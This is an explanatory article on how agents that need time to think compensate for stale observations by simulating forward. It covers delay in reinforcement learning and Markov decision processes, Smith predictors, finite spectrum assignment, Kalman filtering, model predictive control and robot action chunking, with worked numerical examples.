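# How an agent that needs time to think can act in the present by simulating forward from past observations

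## Why an agent's observations are out of date when it acts

In artificial intelligence and decision theory, an agent is anything that takes in observations and chooses actions, such as a robot, a chess program, or a person. Choosing takes time, and the world usually changes in the meantime, so the agent acts in a world that differs from the one it observed. One remedy is forward simulation, in which the agent starts from its last observation, predicts the state of the world when its action will take effect, and plans for that state. People do this when they throw a ball to someone who is running. The procedure is easy to describe for a moving ball, but it becomes much harder when the simulated world contains the agent itself or other agents that are predicting it.

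Suppose a robot arm must intercept a ball rolling along a table at 2 m/s. The camera records the ball at the 0 m mark, and the robot plans for 0.5 s before the arm moves. By then the ball is at 1 m, so even the best possible plan for a ball at 0 m misses by 1 m, assuming the arm moves instantly. The error is proportional to the thinking time, so with a faster computer that needs only 0.1 s, the arm still misses by 20 cm. Taking a second picture at 0.5 s does not help if the robot then thinks for another half second, because the ball reaches 2 m and the arm is again 1 m behind. Poole and Mackworth's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* notes that an agent gains little by spending ten minutes to find out what it should have done ten minutes ago.

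The thinking time, T, is the time from the observation to the moment of action, when the chosen action takes effect. For the robot, T is 0.5 s. T includes every delay in between, so a slow camera or motor also lengthens it, although the example counts only computing time. An observation is stale when it describes the world as it was before the agent began to think and the agent uses it to choose an action that takes effect later.

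The agent's world-model is its internal description of how states of the world follow from earlier states and actions. The robot's world-model can be as simple as a rule that the ball's position increases by 2 m every second unless something touches it. A belief is a probability distribution over the possible states of the world at a given time. A sharp camera may give the robot a very precise belief about where the ball was at 0 s, but the robot needs a belief about the ball's position at 0.5 s, which no camera can supply.

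### The turn-based picture

Much of the theory of rational agents leaves out the delay between observing and acting. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) defines an agent as a system that interacts with its environment in numbered cycles. In cycle k the agent outputs an action, which may depend on everything the two have exchanged so far. The environment then returns a new perception and cycle k+1 begins, so k counts exchanges rather than seconds. Hutter's AIXI, an idealised agent that weighs all computable environments and picks the action with the highest expected reward, works within this scheme. Formally, the agent and the environment are two Turing machines (abstract computers) that share a pair of tapes, and neither can read a symbol before the other has written it.

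In *Gödel Agents in a Scalable Synchronous Agent Framework*, Zimmermann, Henze and Cremers note that while one machine computes, the other is "effectively suspended", and the agent cannot tell whether its latest perception took a second or a billion years to produce. In such a world, the ball stops at the 0 m mark when the robot begins to think and rolls on once the arm has moved. By definition, thinking takes no time there, however long the computation runs.

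Hutter made this choice so that he could study how few cycles an agent needs to learn, separately from how much it computes in each cycle. He counts that separation among the main insights of the theory. He also acknowledges that computation time matters in the real world, and offers a time-limited variant, AIXItl, which limits the computation per cycle but still works in cycles.

Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, also usually assumes that the state doesn't change while the agent chooses an action. Its standard formalism is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and a probability p(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′. Ramstedt and Pal (2019), in *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, call the usual way of running it turn-based. The agent sees the state at step t and chooses an action, and the environment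 applies the action to that same state. In their real-time alternative, the agent has exactly one step to choose, so the action that takes effect at step t is based on the state at step t−1. The robot and its ball are an example of this, with steps of half a second.

Ramstedt and Pal also prove that the turn-based formalism can represent this delay if the state includes the action that has been chosen but has not yet taken effect. Markov decision processes can therefore include thinking time, but researchers leave it out by pausing a simulated environment while the agent chooses or by making the choice take negligible time. *Finding the Time to Think* (2026) includes it in full. The environment advances one frame at fixed intervals and applies whatever action the agent has submitted by then, or a default such as doing nothing. This slightly changes the idea of an agent, which becomes a procedure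 that runs in time and must have some output at every frame, rather than a function from states to actions.

The turn-based assumption is harmless when the world pauses while the agent thinks, as in chess without a clock or editing a code file, but it does a lot of harm when an agent trained under it moves to a world that keeps going. In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to play the video games Frogger and Snake with the game frozen while the model reasoned. They then let the game advance after a fixed number of tokens (the word-pieces a model writes in), whether or not the model had finished reasoning. As that interval shrank from 400 tokens to 50, the model lost at least 97% of its reward.

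That figure overstates the damage done by old information alone, because a model that has not finished when the game advances makes no move at all. Another of their comparisons comes closer to isolating what they call the "stale state problem". They took Snake agents trained in a running game and inserted each new game state into the agents' reasoning as it appeared. With 200 tokens between updates, average reward on the tasks used in training rose from 0.56 to 0.94. With 100 tokens it rose only from 0.54 to 0.57, and with 50 from 0.55 to 0.60. Fresh observations help a lot when the agent has time to use them, but the agent still has to predict what happens between the last observation and the end of its thinking.

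### Ruthenis's three-part proposal

Thane Ruthenis's online essay *Idealized Agents Are Approximate Causal Mirrors* includes this kind of prediction in its general, three-part account of what agents do.

The first is inference, which runs backwards from observations to their causes. Light reaches the eye, and the brain assembles an image, divides it into objects, and then tries to infer what produced them. A reader who sees a news article can then ask who wrote it, which events it describes and what caused them. The robot does the same on a smaller scale when it infers from a patch of bright pixels that there is a ball, and from two successive frames that the ball is rolling at 2 m/s.

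The last part is planning, which also runs backwards, but from goals. The agent starts with the state it wants and works out what would cause it, then what would cause that, until it reaches an action it can take. The robot's goal is to have its gripper closed around the ball. That requires the arm to be at a certain angle, which requires a certain current in the motors.

Ruthenis puts a forward simulation between inference and planning, in which the agent "catches up to the present" by working out what will happen while it is deciding what to do. The "present" is therefore the moment of action, when deliberation ends. The robot takes the ball at 0 m, simulates half a second of rolling in its world-model, gets 1 m, and plans a grasp there. Without the simulation, it would plan a grasp at 0 m and miss. Its inference would be correct and its plan would suit the position it inferred, but the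 ball would have moved by the time it acted.

Ruthenis spends only two sentences on the simulation and is more interested in the symmetry of the two outer parts, both of which he sees as carrying a probability distribution backwards through the network of causes. A utility function, which scores outcomes by how much the agent wants them, can be rewritten as a target distribution q over outcomes, with q(x) proportional to e^u(x). If p is the distribution that the agent's actions produce, then maximising expected utility is the same as minimising the cross-entropy −Σ p(x) log q(x). The identity is correct, but a reader of the essay pointed out that it can mislead. The p that minimises this quantity does not resemble q, because it puts as much probability as possible on the single best outcome. Planning therefore differs from belief, which ought to spread over whatever the evidence leaves open.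 The robot should stay unsure of the ball's exact position for as long as its evidence leaves it unsure, while still trying to make the catch as likely as it can.

Ruthenis opens by saying that he does not know whether this idea is a "fake framework", a mechanistic model that is probably wrong, or a real insight into agency. He adds that it has helped him think, and that its ambitious implications are one reason he is fairly optimistic about solving AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) through theoretical work on agents. He also says that no agent could literally be a causal mirror, which is why the title includes the word "approximate". An agent would have to be at least as big as the universe to infer the state of every variable in it, and it would run into infinite recursion as soon as it tried to model itself, or others who are modelling it.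 Real agents would keep a simplified world-model, and Ruthenis regards a theory of which simplifications are safe as the main piece still missing.

Another reader objected that the picture builds the structure of time into the agent, when time is just a fact of physics. In this reader's view, an agent picks one policy, a complete rule from inputs to outputs, from the set of physically possible ones, and delays only make that set smaller. This seems a fair description of the robot from outside, but the robot can't use it to work out where to put its arm.

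### What "compute-unbounded" has to mean

Ruthenis calls the agent "idealized" and "compute-unbounded", which is in tension with his proposal if it means that the agent computes instantly. The ball would then still be at 0 m when the plan was ready, and the simulation would have no interval to cover. A slow camera or motor would still cause a delay, but Ruthenis has in mind the delay that occurs while the agent decides what to do.

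*Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) describes such an agent. Its program runs on an oracle, an infinite computing device separate from the world, which returns the full result immediately. Orseau and Ring also note that AIXI, if built exactly as defined, would compute forever and never act. In that case T is infinite, so there is no moment of action to simulate forward to. Forward simulation is useful only when T is positive and finite.

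So the idealisation has to mean that the agent has unlimited memory and can run as many steps as the problem needs, but each step still takes time. Ruthenis does not say this explicitly, but it fits his later remark that even idealised agents have cognition "optimized for low computational complexity", since an agent would have no reason to reduce computation that took no time.

### Embedded agents

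Each step takes time because computing is a physical process, carried out by a machine in the same world as the ball. Such an agent is called an embedded agent, a term Orseau and Ring were using by 2012. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) is an informal survey of the difficulties of reasoning from inside the world. It compares two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei is playing a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. He can hold the whole game in his head, and he never has to think about himself because he is not in it. Emmy is "playing real life". She is inside the environment she is trying to improve and smaller than it, so she cannot store a complete model of it.

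Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Alexei and AIXI dualistic and agents like Emmy embedded. An embedded agent is a physical part of the world that it models and acts on. They say such an agent has no well-defined input and output channels, is smaller than its environment, can reason about and improve itself, and is made of the same sort of parts as everything around it.

Delay follows from the last item on the list, though it is not listed itself. In an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), Orseau explains that an intelligent program on a computer will be part of the world, and that the world will compute it. *The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) formally defines an environment that carries out every computational step of the agent through its own changes of state. One of its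 examples is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to their neighbours. Orseau and Ring had already imagined an agent there, a block of cells that must protect a vital pattern from gliders, small shapes that travel across the grid. A glider moves one cell diagonally every four steps, so if the agent needs 100 steps to work out how to dodge, the glider will have moved 25 cells by then. Slowing the grid down would not help, because the agent's thinking would slow down with it.

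An embedded agent that thinks before acting always acts on out-of-date observations, but an agent outside its environment can have the same problem. Alexei is outside his game, and if the game is Tetris, the pieces keep falling while he decides. He can pause the game, or he can predict where the piece will be in half a second and plan for that, and neither requires him to include himself in the calculation. Emmy can't pause her world. During the half second she has to simulate, she is thinking in the same room as the ball, perhaps with an arm already moving or with someone watching her to guess what she will do. If any of this changes where the ball ends up, a simulation of the ball alone will give her the wrong place to reach for.

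## Rolling an old observation forward to the moment of action

The robot's prediction was easy because nothing it did while thinking could move the ball. Many agents also have to account for their own earlier actions, which may not have taken effect when they last observed the world. For many minutes after an operator on Earth tells a Mars rover to brake, the pictures that arrive will still show it moving. If the operator reacts to those pictures by sending more commands, the rover will carry out all of them.

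Forward simulation therefore has four steps:

1. Estimate the state of the world at the time of the last observation.
2. List the actions already issued whose effects the observation does not show, in the order in which they will take effect.
3. Start from the estimate and apply the world-model one step at a time, using one action from the list at each step, until the simulation reaches the moment of action.
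4. Choose the next action as if the simulated state were the current one.

*Planning and Learning in Environments with Delayed Feedback* (Walsh, Nouri and colleagues, 2007) turns this procedure into an algorithm called Model Based Simulation. When the result of an action is partly random, the algorithm uses the most likely result, or the average one if the state is a continuous quantity such as a position.

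The agent can usually write the list in step 2 from memory because it issued the actions itself, but the list has to be complete. The thesis *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that if an agent needs more than one time step to choose an action, a new observation arrives before the agent knows what its previous action will be, which leaves a gap in the list. The thesis assumes that the agent chooses within one step to avoid this. A slower agent has to choose its interim actions before it starts to simulate.

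### The prediction formula

The simplest case comes from control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with steering machines and industrial processes. Let x[t] be the state at step t and u[t] the action that the agent issues at step t, which takes effect d steps later. The world-model is

x[t+1] = A x[t] + B u[t−d]

Here A describes how the state changes without any action, and B describes how strongly an action affects it. With A = 1.1, for example, the state grows by 10% per step unless an action counteracts the growth. If the state consists of several numbers, A and B are matrices, and the derivation is the same.

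Applying the rule a second time gives

x[t+2] = A x[t+1] + B u[t−d+1] = A² x[t] + A B u[t−d] + B u[t−d+1]

Each further step multiplies everything so far by A and adds the next action on the list. After d steps the result is

x[t+d] = A^d x[t] + Σ A^(i−1) B u[t−i], with i running from 1 to d

The first term is the old observation, carried forward as if the agent had done nothing. The sum adds the pending actions. The oldest, u[t−d], takes effect first, so its effect has the most time to grow or shrink and gets the highest power of A. The agent has already issued every action in the formula by step t, so it doesn't have to guess any of them. The action it is choosing now, u[t], first changes the state at step t+d+1, so x[t+d] is the state that action will be applied to.

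Take A = 1.1, B = 1 and d = 3. The agent observes x = 10, and its last three actions were −1, −1 and −2, with the oldest first. Step by step, the simulation gives

- 1.1 × 10 − 1 = 10
- 1.1 × 10 − 1 = 10
- 1.1 × 10 − 2 = 9

The formula gives the same answer in one step: 1.331 × 10 − 1.21 − 1.1 − 2 = 9. An agent that simulates the growth but leaves out its own pending actions gets 13.31, and one that doesn't simulate at all uses the stale value, 10.

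Suppose the agent wants the state to be 0 one step after its new action takes effect. Since 1.1 × 9 = 9.9, the right action is −9.9. The table shows the result for each of the three values.

| What the agent uses | Value | Action it chooses | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full simulation | 9 | −9.9 | 0 |
| Stale observation | 10 | −11 | −1.1 |
| Simulation without pending actions | 13.31 | −14.64 | −4.74 |

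In this example, simulating the growth without the pending actions is worse than not simulating at all. The pending actions were already cancelling the growth, so the agent that left them out corrected for the growth a second time. If no actions had been pending, the right forecast would have been 13.31, not 10.

Errors of this kind can build up when the agent acts at every step. Suppose the same system is at rest at 0 with no actions pending, and a knock pushes it to 10. An agent that always multiplies its latest observation by −1.1 issues −11, then −12.1, then −13.31, because it sees no improvement until its first action takes effect. By then three more corrections are pending. The state falls to −47 by step 8 and rises to 163 by step 14, and the swings keep growing. An agent that uses the formula forecasts 13.31 and issues −14.641. One step later it observes 11, forecasts 1.331 × 11 −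 14.641 = 0, and does nothing more. The state reaches 0 at step 4 and stays there.

### Smith's predictor

Engineers had a version of this method long before reinforcement learning researchers adopted it. In 1957, Otto J. M. Smith proposed a controller that *Time Delays in Control Systems* (Mirkin, 2024) describes as the first type designed specifically for systems with this kind of delay.

Smith's controller contains a model of the plant, the system under control. The model receives each action immediately and responds without delay. The controller also keeps a copy of the model's output delayed by d steps. The difference between the current and delayed outputs is the effect of the actions that have not yet shown up in the measurements. The controller adds this difference to the latest measurement and bases its next action on the sum.

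If the model is accurate, the sum behaves like the output of a plant with no delay. An engineer can then design the rest of the controller as if the delay did not exist, and the real plant will respond to instructions in the same way, only later. This helps because designing a controller directly for a delayed plant is hard even when the plant is simple.

The scheme fails for most unstable plants, in which a small disturbance grows by itself. The plant with A = 1.1 is one example. Suppose a knock again pushes it from 0 to 10. The model has received no actions, so its output is 0 and the controller's sum is 10. The controller issues −11, which would be right if there were no delay. At the next step the plant is at 11 and the model is at −11, so the sum is 0 and the controller issues nothing more. The −11 reaches the plant when the state would otherwise have become 14.641, and leaves it at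 3.641. The state then grows by 10% per step and passes 10 again at step 15, while the sum stays at exactly 0.

The reason is that Smith's predictor carries the actions forward in time but not the observation. The knock enters the sum as 10, although it will have grown to 13.31 when the first correction arrives. The factor A^d in the prediction formula accounts for this growth, but Smith's sum omits it. If A were 0.9, the part the controller misses would die away by itself. If A were 1, as in a tank that keeps its level when nobody touches the taps, A^d would also be 1 and omitting it would make no difference. Mirkin's general analysis makes an exception for this case too.

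Keiji Watanabe and Masami Itō later fixed the scheme by changing the controller's internal model. The resulting signal is still free of delay, but it no longer predicts the plant's output.

### Finite spectrum assignment

Finite spectrum assignment solves the problem more directly, by using the whole prediction formula. The controller measures the state, computes x[t+d], and multiplies it by a gain K:

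u[t] = K (A^d x[t] + Σ A^(i−1) B u[t−i])

The engineer picks the K that would work if there were no delay. The agent in the example used this method with K = −1.1 and brought the state to 0 in four steps. The method also works for unstable plants, because the controller starts each new simulation from the measured state. If a disturbance moves the plant, the next measurement includes the effect, and the factor A^d carries it forward. In continuous time, the method is the same except that e^(Aτ) replaces A^d for a delay of τ seconds, and an integral over the last τ seconds of actions replaces the sum.

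The name comes from a 1979 paper by Andrzej Manitius and Andrzej Olbrot, although Mirkin traces the ideas to the late 1960s. The spectrum of a system is the set of rates at which disturbances in it grow, shrink or oscillate. In continuous time, a system whose controller reacts to old measurements generally has infinitely many such rates, because its future depends on everything the controller did during the last τ seconds. With the predictor, the system has only as many rates as the plant has state variables, and they are the eigenvalues of A + BK, just as they would be without a delay. In the example, A + BK is 1.1 − 1.1 = 0, so a disturbance disappears one step after the first correction begins to act.

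All this assumes an exact model and an exactly known delay. Mirkin writes that control engineers often regard prediction as an "incautious business" for this reason, and he gives an argument for the formula that does not start from prediction. He treats the delayed system as an ordinary one whose state consists of x[t] and the d pending actions. The standard controller for such a system is a weighted sum of all these quantities. The pending actions don't need to be controlled, since each drops off the list after d steps regardless. If the engineer chooses the weights so that the controller changes only the behaviour of the plant itself, the weighted sum equals K times the predicted x[t+d], which is the same formula.

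The argument also covers machines whose parts respond with different delays, such as a robot whose wheels react after one step and whose arm reacts after five. The weighted sum still gives a working controller, but Mirkin notes that it may be hard to interpret as a prediction. The agent no longer has a single moment of action to simulate forward to.

### Noisy observations and the Kalman filter

So far we have assumed that the agent knows the exact state at the time of the observation. Real measurements contain errors, and random disturbances affect the system between them. *Optimal control of linear systems with time-delay and observation noise* (Kleinman, 1969) derives the optimal controller for a linear system with delayed measurements, Gaussian (bell-curve) noise and a quadratic penalty, meaning that doubling an error quadruples its penalty. The controller consists of a Kalman filter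 followed by a predictor.

A Kalman filter keeps an estimate of the state and of how uncertain that estimate is. At each step it uses the world-model to predict the next measurement, compares the prediction with the actual measurement, and moves its estimate part of the way towards the measurement. The less reliable the measurement is relative to the prediction, the less the estimate moves. Suppose the filter predicts that the ball is at 1.00 m and the camera measures 1.04 m. If both have the same variance (the average squared error), the new estimate is 1.02 m. If the camera's variance is three times the prediction's, the estimate moves only a quarter of the way, to 1.01 m.

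In Kleinman's controller, the filter estimates the state at the time of the last measurement, the predictor carries this estimate forward across the delay, and the controller chooses its action from the predicted state. Ruthenis's account follows the same order of inference, simulation, and planning. Under Kleinman's assumptions, no other way of using the same measurements has a lower expected cost.

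Those assumptions let his controller work with a single best estimate. In a linear system with quadratic cost, uncertainty about the state adds the same amount to the expected cost whichever action the agent chooses, so the best action is the one that would be best if the estimate were certain. This is not true in general. If the ball is rolling straight at a post and will bounce left or right with equal probability, the average of its two possible positions is behind the post, where the ball will never be. The robot here needs to know both possible positions and how likely each one is.

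### Delay in a Markov decision process

The general case is a Markov decision process, where the probabilities p(s′ | s, a) are the world-model. For example, suppose a robot moves around a warehouse whose floor is a ten-by-ten grid of squares. At each step it can move north, south, east or west, and it learns where it was five steps ago.

The square it last observed is not enough to choose a good move, because the robot may be up to five squares away by now. But the last observed square together with the five moves since then contains everything the robot can know about its position. Older observations add nothing, since the probabilities depend only on the latest state and on what the robot did next. Researchers call this combination the augmented state:

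(s, a₁, a₂, …, a_d)

The augmented state (s, a₁, …, a_d) consists of the last observed state s and the d pending actions, oldest first. When the agent issues a new action a, it next observes a state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a₁). The new augmented state is (s′, a₂, …, a_d, a), with a₁ removed and a added at the end. The transition probabilities depend only on the current augmented state and the new action, so the augmented process is an ordinary Markov decision process without delay. Ramstedt and Pal's real-time formalism is the case in which d is 1.

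Katsikopoulos and Engelbrecht (2003), in *Markov decision processes with delays and asynchronous cost collection*, proved that this works for constant and random delays in observing the state, carrying out actions and collecting costs. The new process differs from one without delay only in the number of its states. For constant delays, they also showed that observation and action delays are equivalent and add up. If observations arrive two steps late and actions take effect three steps late, the agent has to keep a list of five actions, just as it would if all five steps of delay were in observation. The 2023 thesis traces the basic idea to a 1972 paper by Brooks and Leondes.

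An agent choosing an action does not yet know what state the world will be in when the action takes effect, so it cannot know exactly what reward (or cost) the action will bring. Katsikopoulos and Engelbrecht solve this by counting each reward at a later step than the one that caused it, with the right discount (the factor by which the agent values later rewards less). At each step, the agent can then count the reward for the last observed state and the oldest pending action, both of which it knows. Every reward still enters the total once, and the best policy does not change.

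Rewards also must not arrive before the observations they belong to. If the warehouse robot earned a point as soon as it reached the charging station, it would learn where it was before the delayed observation arrived. Researchers therefore usually assume that the reward and the observation arrive together.

### The price of the augmented state

The number of augmented states is the number of states times the number of possible lists of actions, or |S| × |A|^d. The warehouse has 100 squares and four moves, so a delay of five gives 4⁵ = 1,024 possible lists and 102,400 augmented states. A delay of ten gives about 105 million augmented states. A planner that stores the best action for every state soon runs out of memory as the delay grows, and an agent that learns by trial and error would have to visit each state to find out what works there.

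Control theory avoids this growth by using formulas. In the worked example, the augmented state consists of four numbers, the observation and three pending actions, and each extra step of delay adds only one more. The controller never has to list the values these numbers could take, because the same formula covers them all. A general Markov decision process has no such formula.

Walsh and colleagues proved that the growth is unavoidable in the worst case by constructing delayed processes for which every equivalent process without delay needs a number of states that grows exponentially with d. They also proved that planning with a constant delay is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly. In their experiments, planning with augmented states became infeasible for delays of more than five steps. Even so, *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* (2026) describes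 the method as widely used when the delay is constant or has a known limit.

Some alternatives use less computation because they skip forward simulation. Walsh and colleagues describe an agent that waits after every action until the observations have caught up. This works only if the world stays still in the meantime, and even then it wastes time. They also describe an agent that ignores the delay and treats its last observation as current. This can work reasonably well if the state changes little during the delay, but the warehouse robot would often turn into the wrong aisle.

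### Summarising the augmented state with a belief

Most of the 102,400 augmented states are different descriptions of similar situations. Suppose the robot's moves always succeed. If it has gone east, east, north, north and west since it was last seen, it is now one square east and two squares north of where it was seen. The same moves in any other order would have taken it to the same square, as long as no wall got in the way, so their order doesn't matter for choosing the next move.

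Lee, Kim and Han (2026), in *Delayed Homomorphic Reinforcement Learning for Environments with Delayed Feedback*, formalize this idea by merging all augmented states that lead to the same belief about the present state. If the result of every action is certain, each belief puts all its probability on a single state, so there can be no more beliefs than original states. The 102,400 augmented states shrink to at most 100, and the best policy for the smaller process is also the best for the delayed one. The exponential growth disappears because the agent simulates forward before it plans. Walsh and colleagues had already found that Model Based Simulation is exact in deterministic worlds and that its computing time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

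When results are uncertain, the agent has to add up the probabilities of all the ways in which it could have reached each state. With two pending actions, the belief is

b(s₃ | s₁, a₁, a₂) = Σ p(s₂ | s₁, a₁) p(s₃ | s₂, a₂)

where the sum runs over all possible intermediate states s₂. Longer delays add one more factor for each action. Suppose each of the robot's moves succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves it where it was. After two pending moves east, it is two squares further east with probability 0.81, one square further with probability 0.18, and still on the original square with probability 0.01. Model Based Simulation would keep only the first of these possibilities.

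The agent can compute the expected reward of its next action from the belief alone. It multiplies the reward the action would earn in each possible state by the probability of that state, then adds up the results. When outcomes are random, however, two augmented states rarely produce exactly the same belief. Lee and colleagues therefore also merge augmented states whose beliefs are nearly the same, and they give an upper limit on how much reward the agent can lose as a result.

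An agent can hold the same belief about the present in two situations and still need to act differently, because that belief does not include what the agent is about to find out. Suppose the robot's observations are two steps old and the warehouse has a lift that takes the robot to the left or right aisle with equal probability. The robot earns 10 points for delivering to the correct aisle, loses 10 for delivering to the wrong one, and loses 6 for each step it waits.

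If the robot took the lift and then waited a step, its next observation will show which aisle it is in. It should wait for that observation and then deliver, for a total of 4 points. If it waited first and then took the lift, finding out would take two more steps of waiting and bring the total to −2, so it should guess, which earns 0 on average. In both cases the robot's belief is the same, with half the probability on each aisle. A robot that remembered only its belief would have to treat both cases alike and would lose points in one.

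*Directly Forecasting Belief for Reinforcement Learning with Delays* (2025) describes the belief as a step-by-step forward prediction that turns the delayed problem back into the original one. This is true in worlds without chance, but the lift shows that it is not true in general. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Impaired Observability* (2023) notes that, with delayed observations, beliefs do not change in a Markovian way, meaning that the current belief and the next action do not determine how likely each possible next belief is.

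Random delays cause a related problem because observations can arrive in the wrong order. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning under Random Observation Delays* (2025) gives the example of a state that depends on whether a running count is odd or even. Suppose each coin toss that lands heads adds one to the count, and the result of one toss is late. Until it arrives, the agent's belief is split evenly between odd and even. The agent can then work out the answer only if it still has the results of the other tosses, because the even split doesn't record them. An agent can always compute its belief from its observations and actions but can't recover them from the belief, so it should keep them until the missing observations have arrived.

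## What the agent does while it is still thinking

An agent that needs several time steps to choose an action has to do something between the observation and the moment it acts on its choice, even if it only stands still. These interim actions affect the state from which the new plan will start, so the simulation has to include them.

Suppose the robot arm now rides on a cart that drifts at 0.4 m/s in the same direction as the ball, and both are at the 0 m mark when the camera takes its picture. Half a second later the ball is at 1 m and the cart is at 0.2 m, so the arm has to reach 0.8 m ahead of the cart. A robot that simulates only the ball reaches 1 m ahead and closes its gripper at the 1.2 m mark, 20 cm past the ball. The correct reach would have been 1 m if the cart had stopped as soon as the robot began to think, and 0.9 m if it had stopped halfway through. Even with a perfect model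 of the ball, the robot can't work out how far to reach unless it also knows what it will do itself while it thinks.

### Four ways to fill the time

The robot can spend the half second in four ways, which differ in how much it knows about its own behaviour when it starts to simulate.

| While it thinks, the robot | What it knows in advance | How far the arm must reach |
|---|---|---|
| stands still | its own position | 1 m |
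| finishes its previous plan | every interim action | 0.8 m, if the plan was to keep drifting |
| hands over to a fast reflex policy | the rule that will pick the actions | depends on what the reflex policy observes |
| runs several overlapping planners | only the actions of planners that have finished | depends on plans still in progress |

Standing still is the simplest option, but it wastes time, and some machines, such as an aircraft in flight or a robot in the middle of a jump, can't do it. Finishing the previous plan gives the agent the same certainty without a pause, if the plan is long enough to cover the thinking time.

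In both cases the interim actions are fixed before the simulation begins, so they are inputs to it, like the ball's starting position. The robot doesn't have to predict its own choices, which also makes it easier for an agent to include itself in its world-model.

The robot cannot react to surprises while it is thinking. Suppose someone knocks the ball sideways 0.1 s after the picture. The cart keeps drifting, and at 0.5 s the arm reaches for a ball that is no longer there. If the robot takes its next picture at 0.5 s and again thinks for half a second, its first action that takes the knock into account comes at 1 s, 0.9 s after the knock.

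A reflex policy, a simple rule that picks actions almost instantly, can react sooner. An example is "keep drifting, but stop if a hand comes close". The robot knows the rule in advance but not which actions it will produce, because those depend on future observations. It therefore has to simulate the reflex policy along with the ball. If there is a 20% chance that a hand will come close at 0.25 s and make the cart stop, the robot should expect the cart to be at 0.2 m with probability 0.8 and at 0.1 m with probability 0.2.

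In general, let β(a | s) be the probability that the reflex policy picks action a in state s. While it is in charge, the world moves from s to s′ with probability

p^β(s′ | s) = Σ p(s′ | s, a) β(a | s)

where the sum runs over all actions a. Riemer, Subbaraj and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling Realtime Reinforcement Learning at Scale with Staggered Asynchronous Inference*, use this formula for any default behaviour, including standing still or repeating the last action.

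Some recent robots use a large, slow model for planning and a small, fast one for movement. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) points out that this design limits the size of the fast model and needs its own training method.

### Predictive control of industrial processes

Engineers who control chemical plants often let the controller keep following its previous plan while it computes the next. In model predictive control, a controller uses a model of the plant to compute the best sequence of actions for a period ahead. It carries out the beginning of that sequence, measures the state again and computes a new sequence. The standard theory mostly treats the computation as instantaneous, but for a complicated plant it can take minutes.

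Findeisen and Allgöwer, in *Computational Delay in Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, give a simple way to take this time into account. Let c be the longest time the computation can take. At each measurement the controller does the following:

1. It measures the state at time t.
2. It keeps applying the previous plan until t + c.
3. It uses the model and those known actions to predict the state at t + c, and computes the best plan from there.
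4. It switches to the new plan at t + c.

They also prove that the plant reaches its target under certain conditions, one of which is an exact model. The proof shows that the cost of the best available plan keeps falling until the plant gets there. Because the controller included its interim actions in the prediction, the plant ends up in the predicted state, and the rest of the old plan is still usable. The controller can extend that plan with a backup action. The theorem requires that such an action exist near the target and that it reduce the remaining cost at least as fast as it adds new cost. The extended plan therefore has a lower cost than the old one, by the amount the plant has incurred since the last measurement, and the new best plan costs no more than the extended one. If the controller had left out its interim actions, the plant would not be in the predicted state and the proof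 would fail.

Findeisen and Allgöwer illustrate this with a simulated chemical reactor, which the controller has to bring to 375 K by changing the coolant temperature. The controller computes a new plan every 9 seconds, and each computation takes the full 9 seconds. If the controller doesn't account for this delay, the reactor never settles at the target. If it does, it performs almost as well as a hypothetical controller that computes instantly. Most of the remaining difference comes from the first 9 seconds, when the controller has no suitable earlier plan and applies the old steady coolant setting.

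This controller still can't use any information that arrives between the measurement and the moment of action. *The Advanced Step NMPC Controller* (Zavala and Biegler, 2009) reduces this problem for nonlinear model predictive control (NMPC) by splitting the computation into a slow part and a fast part. At step k−1, its controller uses the current state and the action it is about to apply to predict the state at step k, then computes a full plan for that predicted state in the background. When step k arrives, it measures the actual state and corrects the plan for the difference.

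The correction relies on the sensitivity, which is the rate at which the best action changes with the starting state. In the worked example from the previous section, the best action was −1.1 times the state, so the sensitivity is −1.1. If the controller predicts a state of 9, it prepares the action −9.9. If it then measures 9.5, it adds −1.1 × 0.5 = −0.55 and applies −10.45, the same action it would have computed from scratch. In a nonlinear plant the correction is only approximate, and when the difference between prediction and measurement is small, the error grows roughly with the square of that difference. The correction can also go wrong if the difference pushes a valve against its limit, because the sensitivity then changes abruptly.

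The correction is fast because the solver does most of the necessary algebra while computing the full plan. In *Fast Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, D'Amato, Kumar and colleagues tested the method on two simulated plants with random noise and a new action every 60 seconds. For a distillation column, the full plan took 9.4 seconds of computing time on average and the correction took 0.063 seconds. For the start-up of a power plant, they took 50.23 and 0.98 seconds. A power-plant controller that waited for the full solution before acting made the gas turbine's load swing up and down, while the advanced-step controller acted almost identically to an ideal controller without delay.

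The power-plant controller finished its background work with only about 10 seconds to spare on average. On a larger problem, the full plan may not be ready by the next step. *Advanced-Multi-Step Strategies for Economic-Based Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (Yang, Fischer and Biegler, 2013) addresses that case. The controller could also compute a less accurate plan. According to Wolf, a more accurate solution gives better actions, but the controller has to use outdated ones for longer while computing it.

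### Robots that queue their movements

Many recent robots use vision-language-action models, which are large neural networks that take in camera images and an instruction and output movements. These models are too slow to choose each movement separately. A robot controlled by π0, a model with 3 billion parameters, receives a new command every 20 ms, but on a powerful graphics card π0 needs 46 ms to process its inputs before it starts to produce a movement. *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) calls it "practically unattainable" for these models to finish within one control step, the time between commands.

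Designers therefore have the model output a sequence of movements at once, called an action chunk. The robot executes perhaps 25 of these movements and then stands still while the model computes the next chunk. These pauses slow the robot down and make it move differently from the human demonstrations the model learned from.

An alternative is to compute the next chunk while the robot executes the current one, but the new chunk may not fit where the old one has taken the robot. Black and colleagues give the example of an obstacle that the robot can pass above or below. If the old chunk goes above it and the new one goes below, the robot jerks from one path to the other when it switches. Averaging the two paths removes the jerk but can send the robot towards the obstacle.

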